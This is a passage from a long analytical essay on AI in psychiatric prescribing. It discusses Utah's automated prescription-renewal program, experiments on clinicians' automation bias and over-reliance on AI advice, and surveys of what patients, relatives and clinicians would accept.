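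Medical records could fill some of the gaps. The *Policy Memorandum* compares them with the pharmacy records Doctronic can rely on, which show what a patient collected but not why a doctor prescribed it or what has happened since. It gives the example of a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Continuing the drug may be risky because it can set off mania. Officials still decided not to require access to medical records. They argued that doctors and telehealth services also often renew prescriptions without full records, and that a strict rule would exclude patients who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why.

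This is a fair comparison with the most hurried ordinary practice. The argument is weaker for psychiatric drugs because, by the memorandum's own account, missing information matters most in long-term treatment, where a doctor needs to know what has changed, including the patient's mood.

### Whether renewal is a clerical act or a decision

Supporters of automated renewal can argue that a doctor made the important decision earlier, when choosing the drug and dose, which the program doesn't change. Utah already lets pharmacists issue an emergency refill of many drugs without contacting the prescriber, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. Busy clinics also often approve requests with little individual review. If a person's ten-second review of Nora's sertraline counts as a medical judgment, it seems odd that a program's review of her answers to a page of questions does not.

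Even when human review is poor, renewing Nora's prescription is a final decision to maintain treatment by the definition used here, though usually an easy one. If renewal were clerical, the program would only need to check her name, the drug and the date. It also has to ask about suicidal thoughts, mania and side effects, because the right decision may be to stop treatment. If it finds no reason for concern, it extends her treatment for a further period.

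The state has described renewals inconsistently. Its public page on Doctronic calls them "administrative work", while its reply to the medical board described an assessment that "mirrors human clinical decision-making". The May memorandum went further and treated renewals as an exercise of clinical judgment. Officials had good reason to do so, since a company could otherwise offer the service as medical care and then argue in court that it was only administrative.

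Some prescription renewals are clerical. In England, a doctor can authorise repeat supplies for up to a year, and the pharmacist asks before each one whether anything has changed. The doctor has decided how long the treatment should last before someone reconsiders it. Software that released the next packet during that period would be carrying out the doctor's decision, as long as it passed on any problem, but software that issues a new authorisation after the old one runs out is itself extending the treatment.

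The Legion program can extend treatment but cannot end it or reduce the dose. Its published triggers for human review are signs of danger or deterioration, so two good years on sertraline would not prompt a review, although that might be the time to ask whether Nora still needs the drug. A clinician could raise that question at one of the required visits. Otherwise, faster renewal would make it even easier for a prescription to continue after the original reasons for it had gone.

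In the later stages, the program would also perform the act that commits Nora to more treatment, while the physician and the company would be legally responsible for it. Usually the same party does both. Utah therefore goes beyond clinical decision support without making the AI a party to the care agreement. One of the long-term models in the state's slides goes further and would give AI a form of physician licence, with training, a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from an organisation that drafts legislation for American states, also proposes a licensing scheme, but exempts tools that only advise a clinician who keeps the authority to decide. A regulator could revoke such a licence, but a human or a company would still have to pay any compensation.

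### Nora's husband

Under the Legion agreement, the patient, the pharmacist and the program can each send a case to a clinician. Neither the state's summary of the agreement nor TechRepublic's account of its terms describes this or any other role for relatives.

Suppose Nora has slept three hours a night for a week, spent most of the couple's savings and feels better than she has in years. These may be signs of mania, and the program is supposed to stop if it detects them. The program asks how she is, and she truthfully replies that she feels wonderful. Her husband could tell it about the savings, but nothing prompts it to ask him. He can call her psychiatrist, who may listen to him but may not know that she has requested a renewal. He can also complain to the state's AI office, which takes public comments but does not treat patients.

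One remedy would be to let Nora name him, while she is well, as someone who can raise concerns about her. If he did, the service would send her next request to a clinician. He would not have a veto, because the clinician could still renew the drug after speaking to her. He would not have to see her answers either, so they could stay confidential. Nora might prefer to leave him out, especially if they often disagree about her treatment, and the service should then respect her choice.

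## Whether the clinician who signs still decides

Italian law leaves the decision to a doctor, and in Utah every automated renewal goes out under a physician's licence. Rules like these give formal authority to the person whose signature commits the patient to a treatment, but they do not settle who has actual influence, meaning whose judgment the outcome depends on.

Suppose Beth asks for a lower dose. Her psychiatrist is inclined to agree, but renews the full dose after a computer program recommends it. If the psychiatrist would have renewed it anyway, the program had no influence. But if the psychiatrist would just as readily have signed a reduction had the program recommended one, the recommendation determined the dose and the psychiatrist only signed for it.

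Most cases fall somewhere in between. The psychiatrist may read the recommendation, ask Beth a few more questions and change their mind for good reasons, as people do after talking to a colleague, and still be the one who decides. Whether the psychiatrist would have noticed if the advice had been wrong matters more than whether it changed their mind.

### What a real decision requires

To notice when the program is wrong, the psychiatrist needs enough time, information from other sources, the competence to judge the program's output, and the freedom to depart from it without penalty.

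The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites some work in which people relied on automation more when they were rushed and other work in which they relied on it less. The effort needed to correct an AI may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. A clinic could therefore unintentionally bias Beth's treatment towards the AI's recommendations if its psychiatrists can accept one with a click but have to fill in a form to reject it.

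The psychiatrist could get independent information by talking to Beth, ringing her mother with Beth's permission, or reading the notes from her first episode. If software has summarised those notes, the psychiatrist is less independent than it seems, because the summary may omit a fact that would have cast doubt on the recommendation. Competence includes knowing where the program tends to fail. If its developers trained it mostly on people who had been ill for twenty years, the psychiatrist should know that before applying its advice to a 27-year-old who has had one episode.

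The last two conditions are harder to meet in a clinic than on paper. If the psychiatrist overrides a relapse warning and Beth falls ill, any inquiry will find the warning in her file. If the psychiatrist follows the warning and Beth spends another year sluggish on a dose she did not need, there will probably be no inquiry. A cautious psychiatrist therefore has a reason to follow warnings even if there is no official penalty for overriding them.

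### Two early experiments with psychiatrists

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because no program prompted them, for instance by overlooking Beth's sleepless week because no alert arrived.

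Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, studied errors of commission. In August 2019 they recruited 220 American clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists, and asked each to choose an antidepressant for 17 short written cases. Five cases came with no advice. The other 12 came with recommendations that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a machine learning program, and four of these were wrong. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each case as best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0), and a clinician's score for a case was the rating of the drug they chose.

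| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| A correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| An incorrect recommendation | 0.299 |
| An incorrect recommendation with four details from the patient's history as its explanation | 0.262 |

Bad advice lowered the clinicians' scores by a small but statistically significant 0.16 standard deviations, and good advice did not raise them significantly. A clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with the same recommendations. They were about as confident after bad advice as after no advice.

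Explanations did not protect them from bad advice. Scores were lowest when the program appeared to justify its bad advice with details about the patient, an effect of 0.28 of a standard deviation. But bad advice with no explanation produced an average of 0.298, and the margins of error overlap, so the explanation may not have done further harm.

Familiarity with machine learning did not help either. Clinicians who called themselves wholly unfamiliar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who felt extremely familiar. Scores tended to fall as familiarity rose, so the second group's greater independence from the recommendations did not seem to improve its decisions.

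The experiment had no real patients, and the researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model, so participants could not learn how far to trust any one model. The low scores without advice also suggest that ordinary prescribers and the five specialists often disagreed about the best drug. The specialists' view is a reasonable standard, but they did not know which drug would have worked.

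Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, tested whether the stated source of advice matters. They showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists, more than half of them trainees, the notes from four appointments with an invented patient who had depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an AI had produced the summary and recommendation, and told the others that the patient's psychiatrist had written the same text.

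On a five-point scale, participants rated correct recommendations 3.61 on average when they believed a psychiatrist had made them and 3.13 when they believed an AI had. They rated incorrect ones poorly in both cases, at 1.86 and 1.75. Believing that an AI had made a recommendation therefore seems to have lowered ratings more when it was correct than when it was incorrect, though this difference could be due to chance.

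Participants found bad summaries harder to recognise than bad recommendations. They rated the bad summaries 2.95 on average and the good ones 3.60, although they had read the full notes. One of the bad summaries left out the patient's side effects. A psychiatrist who relied on a similar summary for Beth might never read that she feels slowed down. Maslej and colleagues asked only for ratings, so they could not tell whether anyone would have prescribed differently.

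Licensed mental health clinicians showed a similar preference in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, which compared advice from GPT-4 with experts' advice in a Swedish newspaper column. The clinicians could not tell the two apart, but they rated an answer more highly when they thought an expert had written it. Those beliefs were not randomly assigned, so some clinicians may have credited an answer to an expert because they liked it.

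### Newer trials with language models

The recommendations in the Jacobs experiment were little more than drug names with scores, whereas a language model can write a page of fluent reasoning and reply to objections. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it plausible that this fluency makes people more deferential, but reports that none of the research it identified had tested this directly. The trials so far come mostly from general medicine and dermatology, and there appears to be no equivalent trial with psychiatrists yet.

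*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and planted errors in three of the six for the other. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

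The doctors' training evidently did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether training helped. The 14-point difference is probably larger than the effect of automation bias alone, because a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had no useful advice on three cases, while doctors in the other group had good advice on all six.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that suggests experience partly protects clinicians against wrong AI advice. Radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions in a row to build trust, then made nearly a third of the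 rest wrong, a harsher test than readers would face in most clinics.

Many developers hope that citing sources will make a program safer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw the answers of a program called CORA with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether those sources supported CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

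Doctors who thought a source supported CORA's answer did better when CORA was right and worse when it was wrong. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if they thought a source supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if they did not. The last two groups are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Still, checking whether a source seems to agree with the program is what a careful reader should do, and doctors who saw apparent support for a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

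Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found explanations do help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A psychiatrist can easily check a warning that a drug is unsuitable because the patient has heart disease, but nobody can check a forecast that Beth will relapse within a year until that year is over.

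There is less evidence from ordinary work. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten therapists who audit clinical notes for Headway, a large American network of mental health providers. The auditors pass or fail each note on 13 criteria, such as whether it records suicidal thoughts. From August 2025, they saw a language model's verdict and reasons before giving their own. The average pass rate rose by about 2%, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. The large changes were on criteria where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time. The model may have helped them find things they used to miss, or they may have stopped checking for themselves. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, and Headway staff co-wrote the paper.

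*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could tell from the notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment hardly better than chance. This is somewhat reassuring, because it makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the method could easily have missed a few doctors who followed a bad suggestion for a few patients.

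### Why having the last word is not enough

A clinician can also reject good advice because it came from a machine. This undue distrust can harm patients as much as automation bias can, but it gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like independence. If a program correctly warns that Beth's new antibiotic will interact with her antipsychotic and the psychiatrist dismisses the warning, having a human make the decision does not protect her from the interaction.

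In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors started with a wrong answer in 171 decisions where the AI system, CORA, had the right one, and in 61 of these they did not adopt CORA's answer. In another 48 decisions the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer. The doctors made the final decision every time. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87% of the decisions, so the doctors would have done better on average by copying it.

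Other trials also suggest that doctors often do not use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled the research in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026) and concluded that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

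A rule that the human always prevails settles disagreements with the program, but it doesn't help the human judge who is right. It has no effect on psychiatrists who defer too readily, because they never disagree, and it lets those who distrust the program overrule it when they should give way. A rule that the program always prevails would have overridden the doctor in all 48 decisions where CORA was wrong and the doctor was right. That rule would suit Beth's case even less, because no answer key can settle how much side effects matter to her.

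In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether 96 hospital doctors in China would take more care if they knew they would answer for the result. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases and could revise each diagnosis after seeing advice from GPT-5.2. One group learned beforehand that they bore full responsibility, and a second that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group received prompts about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and a control group received no such instructions.

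| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared with developers | 49.6% |
| Prompts when doctor and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no difference. The drop with shared responsibility could be due to chance, but the gain from the prompts was significant. The study needs repeating, since it had 24 doctors in each group and used cases adapted from a licensing exam. Liu and Wu also acknowledge that doctors might learn to ignore the prompts. Even so, the results suggest that liability may not make a psychiatrist read more carefully before signing, though it gives Beth somebody to sue.

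### When somebody says "the system predicts a relapse"

All these experiments tested clinicians, most of them working alone at a screen. In Beth's care, two other people may also hear the output, and they usually have fewer ways to check it than the clinician does.

Beth may say she feels well, and the psychiatrist may reply that the system predicts a relapse. She could dispute the psychiatrist's own reasons, but she has no obvious answer to a number that nobody in the room produced. If her mother had begun to think Beth deserved a chance on a lower dose, she may now keep that to herself. A low score could silence her just as unfairly, even though she may have seen something the phone did not record.

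The forecast can also seem to add more evidence than it does. Beth's mother hears her pacing at three in the morning, and Beth's phone records that she was awake then. If the program predicts a relapse from that record, the psychiatrist may count the mother's report and the forecast as two separate signs of relapse, though both are based on the same bad night.

A clinician may use the tool to end an argument with a patient, perhaps without noticing. When a psychiatrist says "I think you should stay on the drug", the patient can ask why. Saying "The system has you at high risk" makes the psychiatrist's opinion sound like a test result. The score may not even be relevant, because a forecast of relapse on the drug doesn't show what would happen without it. Psychiatrists can ask themselves whether they would have mentioned the score if it had supported the patient's view. If not, they are using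 it to win an argument they should be having openly.

So far this is an argument, with some support from Sim and Choo's work on peer support and from Eisner and colleagues' interviews. To measure the effect, researchers would have to record real or simulated consultations and compare how often patients and relatives drop an objection when advice comes from the clinician and when the same advice comes from "the system".

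### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

The best-studied way to reduce over-reliance is to have clinicians record their own view before they see the AI system's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this worked, but it does not eliminate the problem. The doctors in the CORA study all answered first, and some still abandoned right answers.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before answering or to answer first and revise after seeing it. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and the others 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better. These results count against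 assuming that answering first is always best. But the trial was a poor test of whether doctors resist bad advice, because the AI scored about as well as the doctors it assisted and the researchers planted no errors in its opinions.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the doctors' answers had influenced the program, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. A clinic that wants two separate opinions should therefore hide the psychiatrist's note from the program until it has given its opinion. The clinic could also compare the note with the final decision to find out how often the program changes its psychiatrists' minds, and in which direction.

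A second proposal is to have clinicians write down why they followed or departed from the output. The trials described here did not test written reasons, though the prompts in Liu and Wu's experiment came close because they also made doctors pause at a disagreement. A clinic should ask for reasons in both cases, because if only departures require an explanation, tired psychiatrists will learn to agree. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, a case study of a single product, proposes a design that presents output as a draft, which the clinician must actively confirm or edit when it could affect care. However, a clinician can still confirm a draft without thinking about it.

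Beth might also ask for a second opinion. In the closest trial, other language models provided one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, and the light would stay green if all the models made the same mistake. Unlike the models, a human colleague could meet Beth, preferably before seeing either the AI's output or the first psychiatrist's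 conclusion.

The remaining proposal would let patients and families see the AI system's output and contest it. The trial of PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool that Ostinelli and colleagues describe, provides only indirect evidence about this proposal. Patients saw the same options as their clinician, but the trial could not isolate the effect of seeing them and did not test a right to challenge them.

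Such a right would be worth having only if Beth could both correct the data and reach someone with the power to change the decision. Her mother could contest the output without seeing it, by telling the psychiatrist what the phone had missed.

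## What patients, families and clinicians say they would accept

Most participants in studies of AI in mental health care welcome its advice but want a person to stay in charge of the treatment. This is the main evidence for the claim that people would generally not accept an AI that makes the final decision. But researchers have mostly asked about tools that participants had never used, and they have seldom asked directly who should make that decision.

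### Wellness tips, but not a diagnosis or a drug

*Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2022 survey of 500 American adults recruited through the online panel Prolific. The sample matched the adult population in age, race and gender, and 43% had at some point been told they had a mental illness. *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* (Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from the same month and platform with identical demographic figures, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same 500 people.

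Participants rated how comfortable they would be if an AI did various tasks instead of a mental health professional.

| Task for the AI | Very or somewhat comfortable |
|---|---|
| Recommend a general wellness strategy | 71% |
| Recommend talk therapy | 66% |
| Diagnose depression | 31% |
| Tell someone they have depression | 25% |
| Tell someone they have bipolar disorder | 21% |

Recommending a medication was about as unpopular as making a diagnosis. The stakes may explain much of the pattern, since a poor tip about stress does little harm but someone can lose months on the wrong drug. The wording also matters, because people could not say they would accept an AI's choice of drug if a psychiatrist approved it first, which is how most psychiatric tools that recommend drugs work.

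People were less wary of more accurate programs. When a program gave the right diagnosis 90% of the time but could not explain it, 77% felt uncomfortable. That share fell to 58%, still a majority, when the program was right 98% of the time. Some of the resistance might therefore fade if the tools improved.

Many people who would not let a program replace their doctor would still question the doctor's assessment if a program contradicted it. Benda and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a doctor found no mental health problem, but a program that was right about 80% of the time indicated that there was one. In that case, 53% would question the doctor's assessment, and 17% said their trust would be unaffected. The share who would question the doctor was 62% among people who rated their own mental health as fair or poor, and 47% among those who rated it as very good or excellent.

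More than 80% of participants held the professional responsible for an error made while working with a program. The first paper reports that 7% blamed the software company, but the second puts the share at about a third. Participants could choose several answers, but the first paper's figures add up to exactly 500, so it probably counted only one answer per person. The second paper's figures suggest that many people would blame both the professional and the company.

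### Patients imagining a tool for their own illness

In *Factors influencing patient decision-making on a multimodal precision medicine algorithm for depression*, Glaser, Zang and colleagues (2025) describe 11 focus groups with 44 patients who had moderate to severe depression, most of whom were in an episode at the time. The groups met in Germany, Poland and Italy between April and September 2023 to discuss PROMPT, an algorithm in development that would use genetic and clinical data to estimate whether a patient will respond to antidepressants.

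Patients who had tried one drug after another hoped that the algorithm would shorten the search. Some also thought that a biological result would convince people who deny that depression is an illness. But many would trust the algorithm only if it were right more than 80% or even 90% of the time, and one German patient would rather try a drug than rely on odds of 70 to 30. Patients worried that a prediction of failure could make someone who was already desperate feel even worse. Many wanted to use the algorithm only with a doctor they already knew and trusted. Some feared that doctors would rely too heavily on the result and overlook what was unusual about a patient.

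Their opinions were less settled than a survey would suggest. Some thought PROMPT would diagnose depression or name the exact drug to take, neither of which it is meant to do. Others changed their minds as they talked, including a Polish patient who was at first afraid of the result. Glaser and colleagues point out that most patients in surveys are willing to take such tests, but often because they have false expectations. Some people may also refuse the tests because they misunderstand them.

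For *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American adults between May and December 2024. All reported having obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts and repetitive behaviours disrupt daily life. The researchers recruited them largely through online OCD groups. The interviews covered health technology in general and included only one planned question about AI.

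Participants were mostly willing to let AI collect basic information, track symptoms or help prepare therapy exercises. One liked the idea of phone software that would notice the start of a manic episode but doubted they would like a bot as a therapist. Another had suffered rare side effects from every drug they had taken, and wanted a human to adjust the dose because a formula might not allow for someone so unusual. Others valued a clinician's reassurance, which they did not think an AI could give. Mokhtar and colleagues caution that seeking reassurance is a feature of OCD, so people with other conditions may care less about it.

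Mokhtar and colleagues conclude that participants thought it important for clinicians to keep responsibility for the final decision. The interviews support this less firmly than they support the wish for human contact. One participant did say that prescribing takes training and knowledge that an AI lacks. But in the remark quoted just before the conclusion, the speaker says only that "the doctors or anyone" could come in after an AI's initial analysis. Eisner and colleagues interviewed people with psychosis, who also wanted human oversight, in their case of relapse alerts.

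### Patients who had used an AI

The patients in these studies mostly judged tools they had to imagine. Hlynsson, Vernmark and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, interviewed 11 people treated for social anxiety in a Swedish trial where an AI assistant replaced the support of a human therapist. The assistant, built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked reflective questions, sent reminders and offered encouragement. Patients could send it up to 75 messages a day.

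Patients liked being able to write to the AI system in the evening or in a difficult moment instead of waiting for a weekly appointment. One praised it for patiently explaining the same thing over and over. They also valued its privacy, which matters a good deal to people who fear being judged, and one had told no friends about the treatment. But they kept comparing it with a human therapist and felt something was missing. One patient found it artificial and needlessly cheerful.

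Another patient recalled that the AI would suggest something to try, and that the conversation ended naturally "if we agreed that I should do it". People talk about their therapists in the same way, and this is the closest any of these studies comes to a patient treating an AI as a party to the care agreement. The patient may have meant only that the suggestion seemed sensible, without thinking that the AI owed them anything.

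Eleven telephone interviews, averaging 20 minutes, cannot show what patients in general would accept. The patients interviewed had agreed to a trial of AI treatment and then volunteered to talk about it. Their average score on a social anxiety questionnaire had also fallen from 66 to 52, which may have made them more favourable towards the AI. It provided psychological support, so their experience is weak evidence of whether they would let an AI stop or change their medication.

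Outside trials, many people use AI for their mental health without anyone prescribing it. Mokhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 sample of 499 American adults with self-identified mental health conditions, nearly half of whom had used a chatbot for psychological support in the past year. Some may have done so because they could not find a therapist or needed support in the middle of the night. Their use of chatbots suggests that what people say they would be comfortable with is a poor guide to what they will do when they need help, though using a chatbot does not mean letting it make the final decision.

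### What clinicians would keep and what they would hand over

The evidence from doctors comes from 42 interviews, half with psychiatrists and half with family physicians, held between February and April 2022 in a single American health system. Of the doctors invited, 29% took part. Each discussed two or three of four imaginary tools. One chose drugs with the help of genetic data, another provided therapy by chatbot, another suggested diagnoses, and another flagged patients at risk of suicide. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports on the interviews, and *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* (Weir, Stroud and colleagues, 2025) analyses what the same doctors said about their relationships with patients.

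The doctors expected to keep using their own judgement and thought that an AI's recommendation should need a physician's "stamp of approval". One family physician was content to receive information from an AI as long as the doctor still made the decision, but also hoped that AI would "cut out doctors when they're not needed" and automate many of the warnings that doctors now click through. These wishes are compatible, but someone has to determine which decisions need a doctor. In Utah, state officials and the medical board could not agree on whether a prescription renewal needs one.

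One psychiatrist thought that a patient who said "I agree with the machine and not you" would start a good discussion. A family physician expected the computer's output to help persuade reluctant patients to have more tests or change their medication, because they would see that "it's not just me telling them". Stroud and colleagues count this as support for shared decision making, which it could be if the patient can examine the output and disagree with it.

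Doctors and the public may also disagree about disclosure. The doctors favoured openness but wanted to decide when and how to mention AI. Some would be less inclined to say "artificial intelligence" to a patient with a history of paranoia. In the American survey, more than nine in ten people thought it important for a doctor to tell them if a program had helped in the decision to prescribe an antidepressant. Because Beth has had psychosis, a doctor might choose vaguer words with her. That could spare her needless worry, but the survey suggests that she might still want to know.

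Doctors want to keep control partly because they fear blame. A psychiatrist told Stroud and colleagues that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Psychologists had similar worries in the other half of the Swedish study. In January and February 2026, 808 psychologists, interns and master's students wrote down their reactions to two hypothetical uses of AI. Many were enthusiastic about simulated patients for training but much warier of a "digital twin", an avatar that would talk to their clients between sessions. They wanted to control what it said in their name, and one did not want to "answer for something I haven't done". They also wanted to make sure clients knew when they were talking to the avatar.

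Some psychologists also feared that constant support would make clients dependent, whereas patients in the same study valued being able to reach the AI at any time. Hlynsson and colleagues warn that the two groups were judging different things, so the study does not show that patients want AI treatment and psychologists oppose it. Clinicians' answers also reflect their own interests. A family physician in the American interviews felt that a decision tool infringed on years of training, and may be right about the tool but also has a personal reason to object to it.

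### The missing relatives

None of these psychiatric studies set out to ask relatives for their views. Some patients in the PROMPT groups said that during acute episodes they needed a relative or doctor to help them decide. One had gone to an appointment with his wife because he could do little more than sit in the chair. Her opinion of the algorithm might have mattered a great deal at that point, but the researchers did not ask her. Eisner and colleagues likewise interviewed only patients.

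The studies do not focus on dementia or child psychiatry. This is a serious gap because in both fields a relative may have legal authority to consent, and so could decide whether to accept an AI's advice. Even a family without that authority may have to live with the result of a wrong forecast.

Some evidence comes from kidney medicine. Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues interviewed 36 patients at a German transplant centre for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026). They asked about software that estimates the risk of losing the new kidney within 360 days. A support person, in nine cases a spouse, joined 21 of the interviews. For final treatment decisions, 30 of the 36 patients trusted their doctor more than the AI, six had mixed views and none trusted the AI more.

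Many participants imagined the patient and support person as a unit that would decide with the doctor, while the AI supplied information. One support person wanted to look at the same screen as the doctor. A patient said the final decision should always be "ours", which the researchers took to mean the patient, the support person and the doctor. This arrangement would give relatives a larger part in the decision than English law gives Beth's mother.

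The comparison with psychiatry is weak. Sassi and colleagues did not count the support persons' answers separately, and a husband might not contradict his wife while she is on the same call. Fifteen patients preferred not to have anyone join them, so the study probably includes more families who get on well than families who do not. A transplant patient and spouse usually both want to keep the kidney, whereas Beth and her mother disagree about whether Beth should take her tablets. A useful psychiatric study would interview patients and relatives separately, include families in conflict, and ask each person what they would do if an alert arrived.

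### How much the agreement proves

The same broad preference recurs across several countries, illnesses and research methods, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one study. It also appears outside psychiatry. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) held discussions with 47 Australians in June 2022. Participants wanted AI to give them more information about their health, but not to make decisions about their care or replace contact with their doctors. About nine in ten had a university degree, so they were not typical of Australians.

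Much of the evidence is also old for a fast-changing field. The American public, the American doctors and the Australians all gave their views before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, many people have become used to asking an AI for advice, and many have seen it make mistakes, so attitudes may have moved in either direction.

A larger problem is that the questions often ask people to choose between a human professional and an AI, and leave out the patient. Sassi and colleagues sorted answers about final decisions by whether people trusted the doctor or the AI more, which leaves no place for someone who trusted their own judgement above both. The results are therefore better evidence that people do not want an AI to decide than that they want a doctor to. Beth might object to an AI making decisions about her tablets and, for the same reason, object to her psychiatrist making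 them.

The studies also did not cover AI systems with limited powers. A person who would never accept an AI psychiatrist might be happy for a program to renew an unchanged prescription if a clinician would review the case on request. Nora, the invented patient in Utah, might see this as a convenience rather than as giving an AI the last word, even though the program would be deciding to continue her treatment. To find out whether people would accept such a service, researchers would have to describe it in detail, including what happens when it goes wrong.

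If better studies confirmed that nine in ten people would refuse to give an AI the final decision, a clinic would have good reason to take notice. Patients who distrust a program may decline to use it or answer its questions less honestly, which would make its forecasts less reliable. Lawmakers might also hesitate to impose a system that most patients would resent.

The figure would still not show that the nine were right. In the Chinese research that Dong and colleagues describe, professionals often saw relatives as the ones who decided on treatment. Even if many families accept that arrangement, this does not settle whether a patient with capacity should lose her say. Likewise, if most people came to accept AI prescribers, that would not make it possible to hold a program accountable for the harm it caused. Nor does widespread rejection show that a program would choose worse treatments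 than a psychiatrist.

A patient who disagrees with the majority may have her own reasons. For example, if doctors once detained her because of a mistaken report, she might trust a program more than she trusts them. If her psychiatrist declines to prescribe what the program recommends, the psychiatrist should give her a better reason than that most patients would not want it.

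## Why an AI is widely rejected as a replacement for the clinician

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose for Beth and her psychiatrist refuses to prescribe it. She asks why the psychiatrist's opinion should count for more than the program's. Professional bodies and writers on psychiatry have given several answers, which together make an argument with five premises:

1. A party to the care agreement must be able to take on duties and answer for breaking them.
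2. A clinician must be able to judge the individual case, including what the patient does not say.
3. In psychiatry, the relationship with the clinician is part of the treatment.
4. Decisions that may lead to coercion need a person whom the patient can challenge.
5. No present AI meets these conditions.

If all five premises are true, an AI may advise the clinician but not replace them. Replacing the clinician can mean doing the clinician's work or becoming a party to the care agreement, and a premise that rules out one may not rule out the other.

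### The positions of professional bodies

The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2024) says that AI "should function in an augmentative role to treatment and should not replace clinicians". RANZCP's *Artificial intelligence and psychiatry* tells psychiatrists in Australia and New Zealand, "Do not delegate clinical judgment."

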